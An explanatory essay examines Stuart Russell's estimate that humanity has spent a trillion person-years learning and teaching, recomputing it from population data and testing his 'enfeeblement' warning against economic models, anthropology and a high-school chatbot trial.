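# Stuart Russell's "trillion person-years": the effort of passing civilization to the next generation

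## What Russell wrote and said

In the last chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019), his book about artificial intelligence, the computer scientist Stuart Russell estimates that people have spent a trillion person-years over the whole of history learning and teaching what they needed to keep their civilization going. A person-year is one person's activity for one year.

Russell uses the figure to warn that people may stop bothering to learn how to run the world if machines can run it for them. Until now, each generation has had to learn because nothing else could do it. He describes people as "enfeebled" when they have lost the ability and will to run their own affairs because machines do it for them.

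### Russell and the book

Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Fortune (2026), he has worked on AI for more than forty years, wrote one of the field's most authoritative textbooks, and founded a research center on AI safety at Berkeley in 2016. In 2021 he became the first computer scientist to give the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual lecture series, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021).

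Most of the book is about a different danger, losing control of machines. Russell argues that AI designers normally give a machine a fixed objective and leave it to optimize, which is safe only if the objective is complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machine. On the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos, around January 2022, he described a machine that is told to fix the acidity of the oceans and finds an efficient chemical reaction that also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. His alternative is a machine that pursues what people want while remaining uncertain what that is. It learns from how people behave and asks before doing anything drastic. It also lets people switch it off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine is doing something unwelcome. In support, Russell (2022), an essay titled *If We Succeed* in the journal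 *Daedalus*, cites mathematical results from simplified models that he and his colleagues call assistance games.

The long-run worry is about what Russell calls general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do, or quickly learn to do, any intellectual task people can do. He told the podcast's hosts that he settled on the term because it sounds a little less threatening than "superintelligent AI".

### The passage in chapter 10

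The last chapter, "Problem Solved?", runs from page 246 to page 256 of the 2019 Viking edition. The 2023 Penguin reissue also begins it on page 246 and the next appendix on page 257, so page references should carry over. Russell supposes that his proposal has worked and asks what could still go wrong. This is a large supposition, since in autumn 2026 The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* attributed the view in its headline to Russell himself.

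Even if AI can be made safe, Russell sees two ways to fail. Criminals or hostile states may still build unsafe machines, or people may become enfeebled by entrusting too much to safe ones. The chapter spends roughly its last two pages on enfeeblement, which is a different kind of danger from the one Russell usually discusses in public. In New Delhi in February 2026, Fortune reported, he warned of systems that overpower their makers. In the enfeeblement scenario, machines do what people ask, and the harm comes from people asking them to do too much.

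On page 255 of *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that more than one hundred billion people have lived on Earth and have spent "on the order of one trillion person-years learning and teaching" so that civilization could continue. He gives no source or calculation for this figure. The chapter's four endnotes deal with other topics (self-driving cars, Apple's research culture, an interview with the physicist Max Tegmark and the cost of cybercrime).

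Russell then explains why people had to make the effort. Civilization could continue only if each new generation learned what it needed to keep it running. Writing helped, but a book on sanitation can't run a sewer, so someone still had to learn what it said. That remained true for thousands of years as people stored knowledge on clay, paper and disks. The main step in Russell's argument is that machines can act on the knowledge they hold without a person in between, which he thinks is new.

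Russell continues that once the practical reason for passing civilization on is gone, the process will be very hard to reverse: "One trillion years of cumulative learning would, in a real sense, be lost." He omits "person-" here but clearly means the same quantity. People would lose their own understanding of how their world works, which all those years of learning had maintained. The knowledge itself would survive, on his account, because the machines would have it, and the time that past generations spent learning is gone whatever happens.

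Russell himself raises the objection that a good consequentialist (someone who judges actions by their results) would call this an obviously bad outcome, so properly designed machines would never bring it about. He agrees that the machines may well understand that people value competence and independence, and may refuse to help too much. But "we myopic, lazy humans may disagree", and overrule them. He calls the underlying problem a tragedy of the commons, in which choices that make sense for each person ruin something they all share. Years of hard study to acquire skills that machines already have may look pointless to any one person, but if everyone reasons that way, humanity loses its autonomy.

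So Russell thinks the remedy has to be cultural. People would need a movement that turned their ideals away from comfort and towards ability and independence, which he likens to a modern version of the military ethos of ancient Sparta. He admits that this amounts to engineering human preferences on a global scale, something he had urged "extreme caution" about ten pages earlier, at the end of chapter 9. He even suggests that people might need superintelligent machines to help them do it, which is awkward for an argument against dependence.

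Russell closes with the image of a parent who could tie a child's shoelaces but chooses not to. He doubts that humanity's future will look like that, partly because children cannot switch their parents off, and he leaves the outcome open.

### "The Machine Stops" and WALL-E

Russell introduces the count with a short story by the English novelist E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops". The *Oxford and Cambridge Review* published it in 1909, and critics mostly ignored it for much of the twentieth century, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*. In the story, people live underground, each alone in a hexagonal cell, and the Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation by screen. Vashti, who lectures to distant audiences, is content with this life, but her son Kuno is dissatisfied and finds his way up to the surface.

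Meanwhile the Machine is wearing out. Specialists still tend it, but each knows only part of the instructions, and nobody alive understands the whole. In the lines that gave SteynOnline's *Defective rhymes and symphonic crises* its title, people complain bitterly about mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bath water and the poetry machine's bad rhymes, then get used to them. Eventually the Machine stops, and the people who depend on it die.

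In the book, Russell fairly summarizes the story as one in which people grow more dependent, understand less, and replace engineering with ritual. He was less exact on Radio Davos, where he said that Forster called the screen a "video disc". Forster's word is "plate". Russell also mentioned email backlogs, which are his modern version of Forster's bells, speaking-tubes and pneumatic post. He attributed the characters' obesity to sitting at their screens. Forster does describe Vashti as a lump of flesh, but the society he imagines wants its people weak and kills infants who seem likely to grow strong.

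These slips don't harm the argument. The difference between the story and Russell's use of it is more interesting. He told the podcast's hosts that the story is really about losing the incentive to understand one's civilization and to teach it. That is one theme, but Kuno's main complaint, which Russell quotes in the book, is mostly about the body and the senses. Kuno says that people have lost their sense of space and touch, and that their relations with one another have blurred.

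Forster's characters still teach. They give and listen to lectures all day, on ideas that they prefer to get at second or tenth hand. In a June 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell remarked that the most useful thing these characters can think of doing is to follow what we would now call open online courses. A tally of person-years spent learning and teaching would therefore have kept rising in their world until the Machine stopped. The trillion person-years are a measure of effort, but the warning is about competence, and people can put a great deal of effort into teaching and learning while gaining very little competence.

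The chapter's other image comes from the film *WALL-E* (2008), in which people live on a spaceship where machines do everything for them. Russell imagines humanity as passengers on such a cruise, one "that goes on forever". The film is more hopeful, because its passengers return to Earth and start learning to grow food again. Russell expects that kind of recovery to be very hard.

### How the wording changed

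Russell has repeated the figure in interviews, with slight variations. He described it to 80,000 Hours in 2020 as the time people have spent "learning to be competent human beings", whereas the book also counts time spent teaching.

In that interview Russell also explained why he expects the effort to collapse. He thinks our culture values learning, and rewards it with grades, honors and Nobel prizes, mostly out of need. As evidence he pointed to children who grow up abandoned in the wild, who acquire some survival skills but do not speak, write poetry or wonder about physics. On his view, culture built scientific curiosity over thousands of years because it was useful, and when it is no longer useful the rewards may decay "very rapidly unless we take steps to avoid it". The example is weaker than he suggests, because it shows that curiosity about physics needs a culture around it, but not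 that the culture needs a practical motive. Still, the interview makes explicit a premise that the book leaves in the background, that people learn mainly because they have to.

In his introduction to the episode, the host, Robert Wiblin, asked how children who never have to do anything will become informed enough to work out what they want AI systems to do. This matters for Russell's main proposal, in which machines take their direction from human preferences. An enfeebled population would still have preferences, but it would understand less and less of what it was choosing between.

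About a year and a half later, on Radio Davos, Russell mentioned teaching again. He spoke of "a trillion person-years of teaching and learning" and added that the work forms an unbroken chain going back "tens of thousands of generations". That number of generations is probably too high. Twenty thousand generations of 25 years each would span half a million years, but researchers usually date our species to about 300,000 years ago, or some 12,000 generations. The phrase could be right if it includes earlier kinds of human, but the book makes no claim about generations, so it is the better source to quote.

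Robin Pomeroy, one of the podcast's hosts, replied that people today can easily find Shakespeare and the symphonies without going to a library. Russell joked that the young have never heard of Shakespeare or Mozart but can name every character in their video games. He was making the same point he had made about paper, that access to knowledge is not enough, because knowledge and skill pass to the next generation only when somebody learns them.

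The *Daedalus* essay, from spring 2022, gives the warning without the number. Russell pictures a race of lotus eaters, after the people in Homer who eat a plant and forget about going home. The mechanism differs slightly from the book's. In the book, well-designed machines refuse to do everything for people, and people overrule them. In the essay, the machines again offer to stand back, but people find exertion tiring and design new systems that care a little less about humanity's long-term vigor and are a little more helpful. The second version seems more plausible because it requires only a long series of products, each slightly more convenient than the last, and no moment at which anyone overrides a warning. It also shows that the warning doesn't depend on the trillion figure, which indicates how much effort is at stake but doesn't help explain why people might abandon it.

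The figure is a running total for everyone who has ever lived. Russell's next paragraph, about passing civilization on to "the next generation", may give the impression that it covers the effort of bringing up just one generation. At ten years of learning each, however, the eight billion or so people now alive would account for about 80 billion person-years, less than a tenth of the total.

No one measured the trillion person-years. "On the order of" means the figure is a rough estimate, intended to be right to within a factor of about ten, so a true total of 200 billion or five trillion person-years would not prove Russell wrong. When explaining the figure aloud, he has multiplied a little over 100 billion people by about ten years of learning each.

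## Redoing the sum

Russell multiplies a hundred billion people by ten years each. He doesn't adjust for children who died before they could learn much, and he doesn't count time spent teaching separately, although the book's wording includes teaching. Any correction for either is a reconstruction, not part of his calculation.

### How many people

Russell's "more than one hundred billion" agrees with the usual estimate from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organization in Washington. In 2019, the year the book came out, PRB put the number of people ever born at 108 billion, counting from about 50,000 BCE. In *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, PRB's demographers Kaneda and Haub (2021) moved the start back to 190,000 BCE. This added about 8 billion births, an estimate they took from the sociologist Dudley Poston. The 2022 version gives 117 billion, and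 PRB still gave that figure after a 2024 BBC interview about it.

To estimate total births, the demographers take a rough world population at each of a series of dates and assume steady growth between them. For each period, they multiply the average population by the number of years and an assumed birth rate. In PRB's table, for example, the population rises from 5 million in 8000 BCE to 300 million in 1 CE. Steady growth between those figures gives an average of about 72 million people. At 80 births a year for every 1,000 people, 72 million × 8,000 years × 0.08 comes to 46 billion births, which matches the table.

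That period accounts for about 40% of everyone ever born, and almost no records survive from it. PRB says that no demographic data exist for more than 99% of the human past. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* notes that some sources put the population in 1 CE at 170 million rather than 300 million. Using the lower figure reduces the 46 billion births to about 30 billion. The article also applies two methods to an older set of PRB's data and gets totals of 93 billion and more than 140 billion people. It concludes that only the order of magnitude is reliable.

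PRB's table also seems to contain an error. It shows 1.1 billion births between 50,000 and 8000 BCE, while the population grows from 2 million to 5 million. At PRB's birth rate, populations of that size would produce about 11 billion births. The formula gives 1.1 billion if the population starts from two people in 50,000 BCE, as it did in the older version, so PRB probably kept the old figure when it moved the starting date. Correcting it would add about 10 billion births.

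The birth rate is a bigger problem. PRB assumes 80 births per 1,000 people because it thinks life expectancy averaged about ten years for most of history. Fabiano and Clare call that life expectancy implausibly low in *The scope of human experience* (2023), background research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. They cite averages of more than 30 years among hunter-gatherers and 28 in ancient Greece and Rome.

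If people lived 30 years on average before 1750, PRB has probably counted too many births. In a population that barely grows, births roughly equal deaths, so a birth rate of 80 per 1,000 implies an average life of 12.5 years. With an average life of 30 years, about 33 births per 1,000 would have kept the population steady. PRB's figures imply that people lived about 1.4 trillion years in total before 1750. Dividing by 30 gives 47 billion births, and adding the 19 billion since 1750 makes about 66 billion. This is well short of Russell's hundred billion, but within the range of 46 to 117 billion that Fabiano and Clare found in published estimates.

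### How many years of learning

Many of these people died as small children. In the early nineteenth century, about 43% of children worldwide died before the age of five, according to What We Owe the Future's *End Notes*. Among hunter-gatherers, about 60% of children reached fifteen, on the figures Fabiano and Clare use. Half is a reasonable round number for the share of people who lived long enough to learn what adults knew. Half of 117 billion births is 58.5 billion people, and each would need about 17 years of learning, rather than ten, for the total to reach a trillion person-years.

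The years of learning are harder to estimate than the deaths, because the total depends on what counts as learning. Anthropologists generally describe forager children as learning by watching, playing and joining in with adults' work, with few formal lessons. A girl who digs roots with her grandmother is learning while she gathers food. Counting every year in which a child learns something useful would give fifteen years or more, and would add back some of the children who died young, since a three-year-old has already learned to talk. The total might be almost nothing for most of prehistory if it included only time set aside for learning.

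Even a pupil who attends school for six hours a day, 180 days a year, spends only about an eighth of the year's hours in class. So Russell's ten years make sense only as calendar years during which learning was a main part of someone's life. On that reading, ten years is a fair guess for the time between early childhood and adult work.

The time that teaching adds depends on how many pupils share a teacher. One teacher for 25 pupils adds 4% to the pupils' time. A parent who taught one child all day would double it, though few parents can have done so for long. Much of the teaching in a farming or foraging family also happened during work that the adults would have done anyway. A generous upper figure is twenty person-years for each child, which covers either ten years of learning with ten years of one-to-one teaching, or twenty years of learning with no teaching counted.

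### Low, middle and high cases

The low case below uses the smaller number of births, the hunter-gatherer survival rate and only five years of learning. The other two cases use PRB's number of births and assume that half the children survived.

| Case | Births | Share surviving | Survivors | Years each | Total person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 66 billion | 60% | 40 billion | 5 | 0.2 trillion |
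| Middle | 117 billion | 50% | 58.5 billion | 10 | 0.6 trillion |
| High | 117 billion | 50% | 58.5 billion | 20 | 1.2 trillion |

Russell's trillion is towards the top of this range. The middle case may be somewhat high, since 66 billion births, 60% survival and ten years each would give 0.4 trillion. But all these totals are within a factor of ten of his. "Several hundred billion person-years" would be a safer estimate.

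### All the years people have lived

Another check is to compare the trillion with all the years people have ever lived. Fabiano and Clare multiply PRB's figure for births in each period by an average lifespan and get 3.7 trillion years. Russell's figure would mean that people have spent 27% of that time learning and teaching, which sounds reasonable.

The 3.7 trillion is probably too high, however, because it combines a large birth count based on very short lives with lifespans two or three times as long. It includes 1.2 trillion years of life between 8000 BCE and 1 CE, which would require an average of 150 million people alive at any time, about twice what PRB's population figures imply. When Fabiano and Clare use the short lifespans that PRB's model implies, their total drops to 2.5 trillion.

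Adding up the number of people alive each year avoids the difficulty, because it doesn't require births or lifespans. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018) does this from 50,000 BCE and gets 1.65 trillion person-years. Dividing PRB's births by its birth rates recovers the populations behind them, which gives about 2 trillion person-years from 190,000 BCE.

Russell's trillion looks large against 2 trillion years of life, because it would mean that people have spent half of all the time they have ever lived on learning and teaching. The middle case takes up about 30% of that time and the high case almost 60%. The high case is therefore close to a ceiling, and it is hard to see how the true figure could be several trillion, even on a very broad definition of learning.

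Formal schooling accounts for only a small part of the total. PRB's table has 15.4 billion births since 1850. Even if each of those people had spent ten years at school, which is far too generous, that would make about 0.15 trillion person-years. Earlier pupils would add little, because schooling was rare for most of history. To get near a trillion, Russell has to include what people learned at home, in the fields and at work, as his wording does.

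### The share of people alive today

People now alive account for 80 billion person-years, or 8% of Russell's trillion, but that total includes ten years for every child who died in infancy. Their share of the middle-case total is about 14%. The living make up 7% of all births, but nearly all survive childhood, so their share of learners is higher. The true share so far is a little lower than 14%, since many of the living are children who have not yet had their full ten years.

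Published figures for the share of all human experience that belongs to people now alive appear to disagree. MacAskill's What We Owe the Future gives about 6% for the years they have lived so far, while Eukaryote Writes Blog gives 15%, mainly because the book divides by 3.7 trillion years and the blog by 1.65 trillion. Fabiano and Clare also get 15%, but they include the years that people now alive can still expect to live.

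### How many generations

At 25 years a generation, our species goes back about 12,000 generations, fewer than the "tens of thousands" Russell mentioned in *The promises and perils of AI*, a conversation published by Robin Pomeroy. The exact count depends on the true length of a generation.

The best evidence on the length of a generation comes from genetics. The number and types of new mutations that parents pass on depend on their age when they conceive. In *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (2023), Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues measured this pattern in 1,247 Icelandic families of two parents and a child, then applied it to 25 million genetic variants whose age other researchers had estimated. They found that the average age at conception over the past 250,000 years was 30.7 for fathers and 23.2 for mothers, or 26.9 overall, with a standard error of 3.4 years.

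At 26.9 years each, the 300,000 years or so since our species appeared hold about 11,000 generations.

*Limited role of generation time changes* tested whether parents' ages could explain how human mutation patterns changed over time and concluded that they explain only a limited part. If something else also changed the patterns, the ages that Wang and colleagues infer from them could be inaccurate. But the generation count doesn't depend much on their method. According to *X-Linked MTMR8 Diversity and Evolutionary History of Sub-Saharan Populations*, present-day hunter-gatherers have children at an average age of about 32 for men and 26 for women. Those ages would give a little over 10,000 generations. Wang and colleagues' shortest estimates, 20 to 21 years for the ancestors of today's non-African populations, would give nearly 15,000.

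The hundred billion people in Russell's sum go back only to 190,000 BCE, where PRB's table starts, about 7,000 generations ago. The phrase would be accurate if it included earlier kinds of human, since PRB dates the first species of the genus *Homo* to between 2 million and 1.5 million BCE, which would allow more than 50,000 generations. For our species alone, "more than ten thousand generations" would be accurate.

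### What the total measures

The trillion person-years are a total of effort, most of which went into learning things that other people already knew. Each child has to learn to speak, even though billions of people have done it before. A village that teaches its children to make the same pots for a thousand years adds person-years to the total without adding to the knowledge of pottery.

So the figure doesn't measure how much humanity knows. In the middle case, about 47% of the total comes from people born before 1 CE, because PRB places 55 billion of its 117 billion births before that date. Nobody would conclude that people had worked out nearly half of present knowledge by then. The total would also keep growing if discovery stopped, as long as children kept learning what their parents knew.

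The trillion person-years also isn't the effort needed to rebuild civilization after a break. Bringing up a population of today's size takes 80 billion person-years, and people have to put in that effort anyway, because everyone dies. Rebuilding could take less than that if good books and a few experts survived and a smaller population were enough. It could also take far more if people had to rediscover by trial and error what their ancestors had found out over centuries. The trillion doesn't help to choose between these possibilities, because it combines the effort of finding things out with the much larger effort of passing them on.

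A yearly figure better shows the effort needed to keep civilization going now. PRB's table implies about 140 million births a year since 2010. If each child spends ten years learning, passing civilization on takes about 1.4 billion person-years a year, not counting teachers' time. At that rate, it would take about 700 years to reach a trillion.

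## Does the warning follow from the number?

Russell's argument has six steps:

1. Books and other records store knowledge but can't act on it.
2. So civilization has continued only because each generation learned how to run it.
3. Capable machines can store knowledge and also act on it.
4. Once machines run civilization, people lose the practical reason to learn how it works.
5. Without that reason, most people stop learning.
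6. The loss is very hard to reverse.

None of these steps needs the trillion. Russell uses the figure to describe the history and to say how much people stand to lose.

The number gives the warning some support, because learning takes up a large part of human life. In the middle case above, it accounts for about 30% of all the time people have ever lived. People presumably had a strong reason to put in that much effort, and they might be glad to stop if the reason went away. But this argument rests on the roughly ten years each person spends learning, and adding up those years for everyone who has ever lived doesn't strengthen it.

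The total is less helpful as a measure of loss. Past generations used what they learned, so their effort wasn't wasted, whatever happens next. The number could even support the opposite conclusion, because if passing civilization on takes about 1.4 billion person-years a year, machines that made this unnecessary would free a great deal of time. Russell welcomes some of that. In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a Future of Life Institute conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, he said that the powerful have used everyone else as robots for most of history, and that real robots are now ending this. Some of the trillion person-years went into learning to do that robot-like work.

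Russell's argument also needs a premise about value, that people are better off, or at least safer, if they are competent. He gives this premise half a sentence in the book, calling autonomy and competence important parts of how we prefer to live. A reader who rejects it will think that no longer having to teach each generation saves effort, and won't see the loss that Russell does.

Reviewers have said little about the passage. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, from January 2020, concentrates on the debate over AI risk, Russell's own research and current misuses of AI. Another review, *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, mentions neither the number nor enfeeblement. Nobody seems to have disputed the trillion figure in print. People working on related questions offer more useful tests of the argument.

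### Records and machines

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the god Theuth offers the art of writing to an Egyptian king, Thamus, and promises that it will improve people's memories. Thamus replies that people will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. He was partly right, since few people now learn long poems by heart, but writing didn't end learning. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites the long record of such alarms as evidence against a recent economic model of "knowledge collapse".

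Russell would answer that writing still left the reader with something to do. Plato's Socrates complains that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words back, so the reader has to work out what they mean and how to apply them. But a machine can run the sewers without anyone understanding how it's done.

Russell draws the difference too sharply, because machines have long acted on human knowledge. Most people who wear cloth from an automatic loom can't weave, but somebody had to design the loom, mend it and decide what it should make, so some people still needed to understand weaving. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people might slowly lose influence to AI, makes a similar point about calculators. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to know when arithmetic is needed, and AI systems can increasingly make that judgment too.

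A machine that removed the need for anyone to understand the work would be new. Russell's general-purpose AI would do that by definition. The inference from the number to the warning is much weaker for machines that still need expert supervision.

### When no one understands a part

No one today understands the whole of civilization. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which depends on farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, among many others. The customer can get the coffee without knowing anything about their work. If ignorance on this scale does no harm, it is unclear why a little more would matter.

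It matters when nobody is left who understands a part of the system. A customer who doubts the water supply can't check it, but an expert can, and the expert can also explain a fault, train a successor or refuse a dangerous order. If only machines understood the water supply, people would have to judge it by its results. They would notice dry taps at once, but they might miss a slow decline in quality for years, as Forster's characters get used to bad fruit. A second machine could check the first and would probably catch many faults, but people would still be trusting a machine. Kulveit and colleagues raise the same difficulty about government, where reviewing an AI system's decisions may take more AI.

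The number of people who understand each essential system would be a better guide to the danger than the number of person-years, because widespread knowledge of astronomy wouldn't help a society in which no one understood drains.

### Would people stop learning?

Earlier automation didn't remove the practical reason to learn. Slate Star Codex said in 2020 that automation seemed as if it should be destroying jobs, but the evidence suggested it wasn't. Kulveit and colleagues reply that past machines took over narrow tasks and let people move to more complex ones, while AI may compete with people at nearly everything.

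They also expect the incentive to weaken before the machines are ready. If a machine looks likely to take over a job in ten years, neither workers nor employers have much reason to spend those years on training. They call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it is the part of their paper closest to Russell's argument. Governments may also lose interest in public education, which they have funded partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would need fewer of both.

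People also learn out of curiosity and for status. They still study chess, for example, though computers play it far better. Russell replies that culture produces curiosity and rewards it mainly because it is useful. That reply relies on stories of children who grew up without other people, and he told Pinker that the evidence on whether such children learn to use symbols was "very anecdotal". His reply is also a prediction about how cultures will change over generations. Pinker warned in the Future of Life Institute conversation that even the best forecasters do about as well as chance beyond about five years.

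Russell's warning could hold even if people stayed curious. Curious people study what interests them, and that may leave out much of what keeps a city running.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a more exact account of when people would stop making the effort. In its economic model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. One person's effort to learn produces some of each. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult diagnosis learns about that patient and adds a little to medicine. If AI supplies good advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to puzzle over the case, and medicine loses that addition. This is Russell's tragedy of the commons in economic form, since the doctor makes all the effort and other people get part of the benefit.

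Kallel and El Louadi reduce the model to a simple equation for the stock of general knowledge:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

G is the stock now and G′ the stock in the next period. Each period, a share δ of the knowledge drops out of use, and people's average effort, e, adds new knowledge at the rate λ. The stock holds steady when G = λe/δ, so if people halved their effort for good, it would eventually fall by half. It could fall further, because someone with little general knowledge gains less from studying a particular case and so has less reason to try. In the full model, general knowledge can disappear if people cut their effort readily enough and the AI's advice is accurate enough.

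The result depends on how readily people cut their effort, which the original paper doesn't estimate. Kallel and El Louadi note that professional standards, curiosity or obligation could keep effort up. They report that questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT came out. This fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same discussions somewhere private.

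Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations and gives everyone the same preferences. Both omissions matter for Russell's argument too, because a few enthusiasts, or grandparents with time to teach, could keep a skill alive after most people had dropped it.

Teaching can also fail when people still want to learn. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models young workers who pick up unwritten skills by working beside experts. In the model, automating some entry-level tasks raises output immediately, but the best experts may then need fewer novices. The novices they turn away learn from weaker experts and later become weaker teachers themselves, so skill grows more slowly even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same.

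Expertise becomes more valuable in this model, so novices have good reason to want it. They can't afford training, because they have no savings, can't borrow against future earnings, and previously exchanged labor for training, but experts now need that labor less. The effect reverses if automation lets the best experts run enough extra projects to take on more novices overall. Ide's mechanism supports Russell's worry about transmission without relying on his claim about motives, though slower growth is a much milder outcome than enfeeblement.

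### Could people learn it all again?

On Russell's account the machines would still have the knowledge, so a later generation could ask them to teach it. This is a serious objection to the claim that the loss would be hard to reverse. Every generation starts from nothing anyway, so ten or twenty years of good teaching might be enough to restore what was lost.

Someone would have to want the lessons. People who had grown up comfortably without a skill might not miss it, which is Russell's point about incentives. But a few might want to learn it and could then teach others, so general indifference might not last.

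Checking the lessons looks harder, because a pupil who knows nothing about a subject can't easily tell good teaching from bad. An engineering pupil can build a bridge and see whether it stands, but a false lesson in history or economics could survive for a long time. Unwritten skills would be another problem. After decades of nursing by machines, their way of lifting a patient might not work for someone with human arms.

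Relying on machines to teach also creates a timing problem. While the machines work well, few people need the skills they can teach. If the machines fail, or people stop trusting them, people will urgently need those skills but can no longer rely on the machines to teach them.

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, recovery is difficult even though the AI keeps working. Once general knowledge has collapsed, individuals have no reason to start rebuilding it. A summary from MIT describes a two-phase remedy. The government would suspend the AI until shared knowledge had recovered past the tipping point, then permanently limit the accuracy of its advice. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible.

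They also criticize the model for assuming that AI can't produce general knowledge. Russell's machines could, because general-purpose AI can do research. The machines' advice might then stay good while human knowledge declined, and people would have even less reason to change course.

### The Tasmanian case

The Tasmanians are the best-known historical example of a people said to have lost skills. Rising seas separated Tasmania from mainland Australia roughly ten thousand years ago, and when Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had far simpler tools than mainlanders. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but gave up both several thousand years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the isolated population had become too small to maintain difficult skills.

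In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better, by luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average level of skill, z, changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and N is the number of learners. With more learners, someone is more likely to surpass the original. If α were eight times β, for instance, skill would decline whenever fewer than about 1,700 people were learning.

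Dwight Read, also an anthropologist, replied in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the way they lived. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues questioned both the evidence linking population to technology and the assumption that people copy the most skilled person. Henrich has defended the model against both critiques.

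The Tasmanian case gives Russell limited support on either reading. If Henrich is right, people can lose a skill while still trying to learn it, because too few of them practice it. That could happen to any craft that only a few hobbyists still practice after machines take over the work. If the critics are right, the Tasmanians dropped techniques that were no longer worth the effort. That is closer to Russell's mechanism, but it makes the loss look harmless. Either way, they kept teaching their children how to live, and they survived without the lost techniques for thousands of years. They also had no machines to depend on, so their history can't show what happens to people who do.

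### Would machines stand back?

Russell's cultural remedy would be easier to carry out if machines sometimes withheld help. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2020, he sounded fairly confident that they would. People don't want to be enfeebled in the long run, he said, so a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents do when a child is old enough to learn.

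In the *Daedalus* essay, Russell cites a mathematical result showing that a robot that knows nothing about someone's preferences will still tend to take actions that widen the person's choices. This helps less than it seems to, because having more choices doesn't make a person more competent. A machine that ties shoelaces on request, for example, gives its owner another choice but also less reason to learn to tie them.

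The comparison with a parent is also imperfect. Children have to learn because their parents won't always be there, whereas the machines might be. An adult who asks a machine for help and is refused could reasonably resent it, and could look for one that would help.

Changing preferences create a further difficulty. Elsewhere in the essay, Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person's preferences in 2022, their preferences in 2035 or some average of the two. Someone who wants help now may later regret never having learned. But they may instead be content after years of help, and then a machine that aims only to satisfy preferences has little reason to refuse.

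Societies have less ambitious ways to preserve a skill than adopting a Spartan culture. Schools, for example, still teach arithmetic decades after calculators became cheap. Requirements like this could cover some essential skills, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a limit on AI gives up, the more reason people have to get around it, and that countries which hold back may fall behind those that don't. Russell also doubts that people would hold out. In the essay he calls the slope towards more helpful machines "very slippery indeed", although the book leaves the outcome open.

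### Losing influence

Like Russell, Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that civilization has needed people, but their main concern is people's influence. Businesses respond to customers, who mostly get their money by working. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI did this work, both would have less reason to give people what they want, even if every AI system did as its user asked.

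Skill alone wouldn't prevent this. A country could be full of capable, well-educated people whose work nobody needed and whose government had little reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial parallel in the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists produce remarkable work while their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

Conversely, an enfeebled population might keep its votes and property, at least for a time, but understand little of what it was voting for or buying. The two dangers would probably make each other worse, since people who understand less are slower to notice when institutions stop serving them, and institutions that don't need people have less reason to educate them.

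The remedies differ accordingly. Russell wants people to change what they value, while Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing its revenues and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They also suggest requiring AI systems to produce work that people can understand. That proposal would also need Russell's remedy, because an explanation helps only people who have learned enough to follow it.

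## What happens to learning and skill when AI does the work

Russell predicts that people will stop learning what machines can do for them. Researchers can't test this over generations, but they have run many shorter experiments in which people study or work with AI and then have to do without it.

### Practicing with a chatbot

In one of the largest trials, run at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about fifty classes, with nearly a thousand pupils, to three groups (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each of four 90-minute math sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practiced on their own, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. During practice, one group had only books and notes. A second group also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third had a version instructed to give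 hints rather than answers. Teachers had supplied that version with the correct solutions and mistakes that pupils often make.

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the books-only group on the practice problems, but 17% lower on the exam. The exam gap was only about 5 points out of 100, because the books-only group averaged just 32. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher than the books-only group in practice and about the same on the exam.

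When the researchers sent the ordinary chatbot the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it gave the right answer only 51% of the time. But its logical errors on a practice problem made little difference to how pupils did on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the harm came mainly from pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch". A more accurate chatbot might therefore have done just as much harm.

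The pupils who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned any less. This supports Russell's worry, since people who don't notice a loss have no reason to do anything about it. But the exam came straight after the practice and tested very similar problems, so nobody knows how large the gap would have been a month later.

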